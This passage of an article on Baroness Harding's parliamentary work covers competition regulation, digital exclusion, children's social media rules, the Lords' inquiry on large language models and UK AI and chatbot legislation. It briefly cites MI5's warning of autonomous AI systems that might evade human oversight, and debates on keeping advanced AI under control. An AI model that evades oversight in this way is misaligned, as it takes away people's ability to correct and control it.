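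She also described a visit to Google's headquarters in 2012, when TalkTalk was a large advertising customer. An engineer demonstrated a new flight-price comparison that Google could put at the top of its results page, above independent flight-search companies. The heads of some of those companies were in the room. She told the story, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *11 Baroness Harding of Winscombe debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation*, in support of an amendment to help the CMA stop companies using power in one market to take over another.

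Harding argued that the Bill gave a company under investigation many more chances to comment than the businesses it might be harming. CMA officials had told peers that they intended to correct this, but she did not want to rely on their intentions. Viscount Camrose, the minister, worried that consulting thousands of app developers would overload the regulator. Harding replied that the developers were in effect the regulator's customers, and the people it should most want to hear from.

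The dispute about appeals centred on a government amendment to the Bill, made in the Commons, that required the CMA's rules to be "proportionate". The CMA already had to act proportionately, so Harding and Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, feared that lawyers would argue the new word must mean something extra. In Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Debates between Baroness Harding of Winscombe and Baroness Stowell*, Harding pointed out that ministers had rejected extra definitions in the Online Safety Bill because these would create legal uncertainty.

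She was also wary of an exemption for companies that break a rule but can show that the benefits to users outweigh the harm. She called it a "get out of jail free" card. The Bill originally required the conduct to be "indispensable" to those benefits, but the government changed the test to whether the benefits "could not be realised without the conduct". Harding asked whether the new test was easier to meet and, if not, why the government had changed it.

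The Act kept both of the government's wordings. A company can challenge the CMA's decisions at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which generally considers only whether the regulator acted lawfully and reasonably, though it can reconsider the merits of a decision to impose a fine. Harding's point about delay applies to both kinds of appeal, since a company that expects to lose may still gain from a slow case.

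### Digital exclusion

The Communications and Digital Committee also reported on people who cannot get online or lack the skills to use the internet. In the debate on 8 February 2024, Harding said she had worked on the problem for 14 years, which goes back to her arrival at TalkTalk. People used to tell her it would solve itself as older people died. But she said the committee had learned that young people were excluded too, and that technology changed so fast that anyone might fall behind later in life.

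Harding blamed a lack of leadership more than a lack of money, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Exclusion (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024). The Secretary of State had told the committee that no strategy was necessary, and the group overseeing the work was to meet only twice a year. Harding contrasted this with the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had a published plan, clear milestones and at least weekly attention from the Prime Minister. She also credited local community groups with the vaccine programme's success, and later admitted that Test and Trace had been too slow to work with such groups.

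### The schools Bill and social media

On 18 September 2025 Harding made her first speech on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. She supported Kidron's amendments and pressed for a statutory data protection code for education, like the one for online services. When the minister pointed to work already under way at the ICO, Harding asked why the requirement should not be in law, according to Westminster Brief's *Baroness Harding of Winscombe*. The archive also lists an April 2026 speech on phones in schools under her name, but the speaker says she is a teacher, so the speech is evidently another peer's.

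By January 2026 the argument had moved to whether under-16s should use social media at all. On 19 January the government announced a consultation. Two days later the Lords defeated the government by backing an amendment from the Conservative Lord Nash that would have made platforms block users under 16 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK social media ban for under-16s backed by House of Lords*).

Harding called the debate a "cry of pain and anger" from the House but said a ban was not "the right thing to do", according to Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). This fits her 2023 warning that badly designed rules on pornography might push children off general internet services altogether.

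The two sides settled in April, when the government made a binding commitment to "some form of age or functionality restrictions" for under-16s, aimed at addictive features, harmful algorithm-driven content and tools that pair children with strangers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026), Nash told the Lords that his amendment would have achieved exactly this. But the commitment also allows ministers to restrict features without banning children, which is closer to what Harding had wanted since the Online Safety Bill.

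### The independence of the competition regulator

The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer says the bill aims to improve decision-making at the CMA and clarify which mergers the CMA will review.

On 19 May Harding told the Lords that the Bill risked weakening the digital markets regime, which had only just started. She said that AI investment was "like catnip for all politicians" and asked how the government would protect the CMA's independence, according to Parallel Parliament's *1 Baroness Harding of Winscombe debates involving the Department for Energy Security* (2026). She had raised much the same worry in 2019 about ministers who court technology companies while regulating them.

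She had some grounds for concern. In 2025 the government had unexpectedly replaced the CMA's chair, which Norton Rose Fulbright (2026), another law firm, calls a clear message to the regulator. But ministers needed no new law to do that, so blocking or amending the Bill would not prevent that kind of pressure. Harding's own record on independence is mixed. In 2017 she refused MPs' request that she leave the Conservative group while chairing NHS Improvement, although keeping a party affiliation matters less than giving ministers more say over a regulator's decisions.

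## Large language models and AI regulation

Harding's work on AI began with the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The committee, whose thirteen members included Harding, opened the inquiry in 2023, some months after ChatGPT made the technology famous. It asked how the models would develop over the next three years and what the UK should do about them.

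The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written submissions. The witnesses included Google DeepMind and the German developer Aleph Alpha, and one of the last was Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, according to the committee's report *Large language models*.

### Harding's questions to witnesses

At the first hearing, on 12 September 2023, Harding questioned Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce had £100 million and was hiring AI researchers so that the state could test advanced models itself instead of relying on companies "marking their own homework". It later became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

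Harding pointed out that Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. "Dame Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist," she said, referring to the chair of the 1980s inquiry into embryo research. Hogarth asked for patience because he was eleven weeks into the job. He said that warnings about cyber and biological attacks had made national security the first priority, and he cited a practising GP on the board as someone with a different point of view.

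Harding told Hogarth, "I have been in your shoes," presumably referring to Test and Trace, but she kept pressing him. She doubted that a team made up only of AI researchers could build proper safeguards, because she thought the great innovations in science happen where disciplines meet. Hogarth replied that start-ups that try to do everything at once tend to do nothing, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). By 2026 she was making much the same criticism of the institute that grew out of his taskforce.

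On 17 October the committee discussed the government's plan to leave AI to existing regulators, with a central team to support them. Harding asked whether the National Cyber Security Centre, which works across every sector without regulating each in detail, might be a model for that team. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, found the idea interesting but was more worried about areas with no UK regulator, such as recruitment and the way central government runs benefits or taxes.

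Harding then asked whether existing regulators could reach the companies that build the models. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, gave the example of a financial company whose customer service chatbot runs on ChatGPT. The Financial Conduct Authority can hold that company responsible for the chatbot but often has no power over the model's developer, and the company may be unable to find out how the model was made. The competition and data protection regulators can act against developers, but only on competition and data protection matters. Birtwistle called this the big gap in the government's approach, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

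### The committee's report

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. The report records what thirteen peers could agree on, so it is weaker evidence of Harding's own opinions than her questions and speeches.

The committee broadly supported the government but thought it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety". Three months earlier the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted an international summit on AI safety. The committee wanted more work on computing power, skills and university spin-out companies, and asked ministers to consider whether the UK could develop its own language model. It also wanted faster action on near-term harms. Language models make existing crimes easier and cheaper, and the committee named cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation.

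In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 1,000 people in the UK and cause tens of billions in financial damage. It judged such an event unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. Because there were no agreed warning signs, the committee asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models, and said it would be naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. But it called fears of a threat to human life worldwide "exaggerated".

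The committee also warned of a real and growing risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the companies they are meant to govern. Some developers release their models for anyone to download and adapt, while others keep them closed and sell access, and each group wanted rules that suited its own business. The committee recommended making market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, with stricter governance and more transparency in the technology department and the AI Safety Institute.

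This is sensible advice, though an interested party had suggested part of it. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a London company that releases open models, had asked the committee at its first hearing to make competition an explicit policy objective. It is hard to find expert witnesses on AI who have no stake in the answer. Hogarth had been an active investor in AI companies and told the committee that he was selling shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

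The members were blunter about copyright. They said some technology firms were making vast sums from copyrighted work they used without permission, and that the government could not "sit on its hands" for a decade waiting for the courts. They asked ministers to settle the dispute, by legislation if necessary, and to give rights holders a way to check whether a company had trained a model on their work. They also wanted public investment in large, high-quality datasets, so that developers would have more reason to use licensed material.

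The government published a formal response. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, wrote to the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, on 2 May 2024, complaining mainly that ministers were doing too little about copyright. Donelan replied on 16 May. Six days later Sunak called a general election, and the question passed to a Labour government.

### The case for a new Warnock inquiry

Labour had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but had produced no bill by 8 January 2026. That day, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a short debate on whether advanced AI would stay under human control. The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, had recently warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight.

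Harding said the fear of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "very real". AGI usually means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Her view differed noticeably from the report she had endorsed two years earlier, but the committee had looked only three years ahead, and the models had since become far more capable.

Harding argued that whether people can do something is a separate question from whether they should, and that Britain had once handled the second question well. From 1982 to 1984, Mary Warnock led an inquiry into the social, ethical and legal implications of new work on human fertilisation and embryos. It proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive for research. Harding said that scientists could then keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, so the inquiry had set the limit before anyone could reach it. The rule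 has lasted about 40 years, though she acknowledged that people are now debating it again.

According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Harding wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to develop a social and moral framework, then a legal one. She thought the AI Security Institute was doing good work of a different kind. The institute tests what models do and has not been asked to decide what they should do. She also said she would be the first to welcome the technology. That set her apart from Fairfax, who wanted Britain to ban the development of superintelligence, AI more capable than any human, domestically and seek an international agreement against it.

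### How far the comparison holds

Two witnesses had already discussed Warnock at the committee's first hearing in 2023, and both saw difficulties. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, noted that the first birth by in vitro fertilisation was in 1978, but the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act did not follow until 1990. "We do not have 12 years," she said. Hogarth thought the embryo rules had worked because universities and the public sector already understood the science, whereas private companies now lead in AI.

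Innes's objection is harder to answer. Warnock's inquiry took two years, and Parliament took another six to legislate. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords in June 2026 that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at more than 50 per cent. A commission that took as long as Warnock's would not have reported by then.

The 14-day rule needed legal enforcement as well as moral agreement. The 1990 Act made unlicensed embryo research a criminal offence and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to issue licences and inspect laboratories. This works because the embryos, scientists and equipment are in Britain. But the leading AI models come mostly from American companies, and a British customer can use one over the internet even if it was developed entirely abroad. Some developers also let people download their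 models, and no regulator can recall those copies.

Britain still has some influence. According to the 2024 report, developers need energy, computing power and customers, all of which are in particular places. A government can decide which models companies may sell in its market and set rules for data centres on its territory. In the January debate, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do, and who should have access to the most advanced chips. Such measures would control the use of a model in Britain and some of the equipment behind it, but they would not stop a company in California from training it.

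The AI Security Institute has had some success in getting access to foreign developers' models. A minister said in June 2026 that it was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That access depends on the companies' cooperation, whereas embryo laboratories must accept inspections.

The 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to measure, and by Harding's account it did not hold researchers back when Warnock proposed it. A limit on AI would be harder to define. Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives in the same debate, complained that governments and companies still use "AGI" to mean many different things. An AI limit would also restrict companies that are already spending billions to exceed it, and they would resist from the start.

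Warnock's work is therefore a more convincing model for deciding what Britain wants from AI than for controlling developers abroad. That could still be useful. Harding called the work a British model for a global technology, and other countries later adopted the 14-day limit, each enforcing it in its own laboratories. To have similar influence, a British commission on AI would need other countries to adopt and enforce its recommendations.

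### The ministers' replies

Lord Leong, replying for the government on 8 January, did not mention Warnock. He said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and that a programme worth up to £15 million would fund research on keeping AI controllable. He thought most AI should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulator of whichever sector uses it, and personally doubted that one bill could cover everything.

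Harding asked again on 26 January, this time about superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, answered that the institute studied the science and its implications, worked with other research bodies and published its findings, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). She said this approach was "bearing great fruit". Her reply was direct but did not address Harding's distinction, since an institute can study AI's effects on society without deciding which of them society should accept.

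Harding made her third attempt on 4 June, in an hour-long debate on whether the UK needed an AI law covering every sector. She said the number of peers wanting to speak showed that the subject deserved better than "two-minute soundbites". She asked for a commission like Warnock's, followed by a Green Paper, which sets out a government's ideas for consultation, and a White Paper, which sets out its firm plans. Lord Harper, a fellow Conservative, had just argued for a short law requiring existing regulators to follow common principles. Harding disagreed that regulators could settle the moral, social and economic questions on their own.

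She also warned that doing nothing would repeat what had happened with social media, where years of inaction had led to calls for a ban. She thought banning AI would be a "really bad idea" too. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer who spoke about AI in warfare, said she was much persuaded by Harding's general approach. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a quicker approach, in which a committee of both Houses would take evidence on a draft bill.

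Lloyd did not respond to the idea of a commission. When Harper asked why the government had dropped its promise to legislate, Lloyd said that AI has many uses and that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, according to Hansard (2026). That is a reasonable case for letting sector regulators oversee a chatbot in a bank, but it does not address AI developers, whom most regulators have no power over, as Harding had heard in 2023.

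### Chatbots and copyright

Harding was less willing to wait for regulation of chatbots. On 18 March 2026 she supported Baroness Kidron's amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, which would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot without a proper risk assessment. The government preferred to give ministers a power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act through regulations later. Kidron said this very broad power was "not matched by substance", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

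In her speech, Harding answered two objections she had heard that day. The first was that Parliament should wait for a general AI bill. She said it would be waiting "a very long time", and that 15 years of trying to regulate social media had taught her not to let the perfect be the enemy of the good. The second was that the risk assessment would be too burdensome. She read out its requirements, which included considering privacy, equal treatment and the choice of data and underlying model, and keeping the document up to date and easy to understand. She called this "the basic foundation of decent regulation", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Baroness Harding of Winscombe contributions to the Crime and Policing*.

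Harding rejected delay in March and asked for a commission and two rounds of government papers in June. These positions are compatible if Parliament deals with known harms now and uses a slower process to decide the larger question of what AI should be allowed to do. She did not make this distinction explicit in June, when she spoke against "a hurried piece of emergency legislation", and a minister who wanted to wait could have quoted her.

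The Lords passed Kidron's amendments that night, with penalties of up to five years in prison (Figueiredo, 2026, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers’ backing*). In April Kidron was still urging peers to insist on her version. By May ministers were saying that the Act gave them a power to bring unregulated chatbots within the rules, the approach she had criticised.

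Copyright reform has moved more slowly. The Labour government at first favoured an opt-out, under which AI companies could train on any published work unless its owner objected. In 2025 Kidron tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. Harding spoke in the debates that May and June, but the government got the Bill through Parliament without the requirement. Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, has since said it was a mistake to start with the opt-out as the preferred model, according to UK Parliament.

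In March 2026, more than a year after Harding left the Communications and Digital Committee, it urged ministers to rule out the opt-out and make licensing the normal route, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). In May the government said it was still working towards a solution. Lloyd ended her main reply in the June debate by admitting that she would not do justice to the subject.

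### The law in 2026

The UK has no general AI law, and the government did not include one in its programme for the parliamentary session that began in May 2026. Jones (2026) called the omission notable in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. Harding was among the peers who asked about it in the Lords on 19 May, according to Church in Parliament's *King’s Speech Debate* (2026). In the same debate Lord Elliott of Mickle Fell, another Conservative, said that buses had appeared 33 times and AI 28 times in the notes to the last six such speeches. According to Hansard (2026), he wanted a strategic review of AI on the scale of a defence review, a proposal fairly close to Harding's commission.

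AI companies and their customers must obey older laws on data protection, equality and online safety. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added a power over chatbots, and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers restrict children's use of them. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking how they planned to enable safe innovation with AI.

The main new measure is the Regulating for Growth Bill. Ministers were still presenting it as their answer on AI legislation on 16 July, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It would let businesses test new products in "sandboxes", controlled trials in which regulators relax some of the usual rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that a successful trial could lead ministers to set the law aside permanently. The Bill is meant to make AI easier to introduce, and its sandboxes would place no new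 duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models.

The AI Security Institute, a unit inside the technology department, has no legal basis of its own. Tarassenko warned in June that a future government could repurpose or close it overnight. He had drafted a bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot for peers' own bills.
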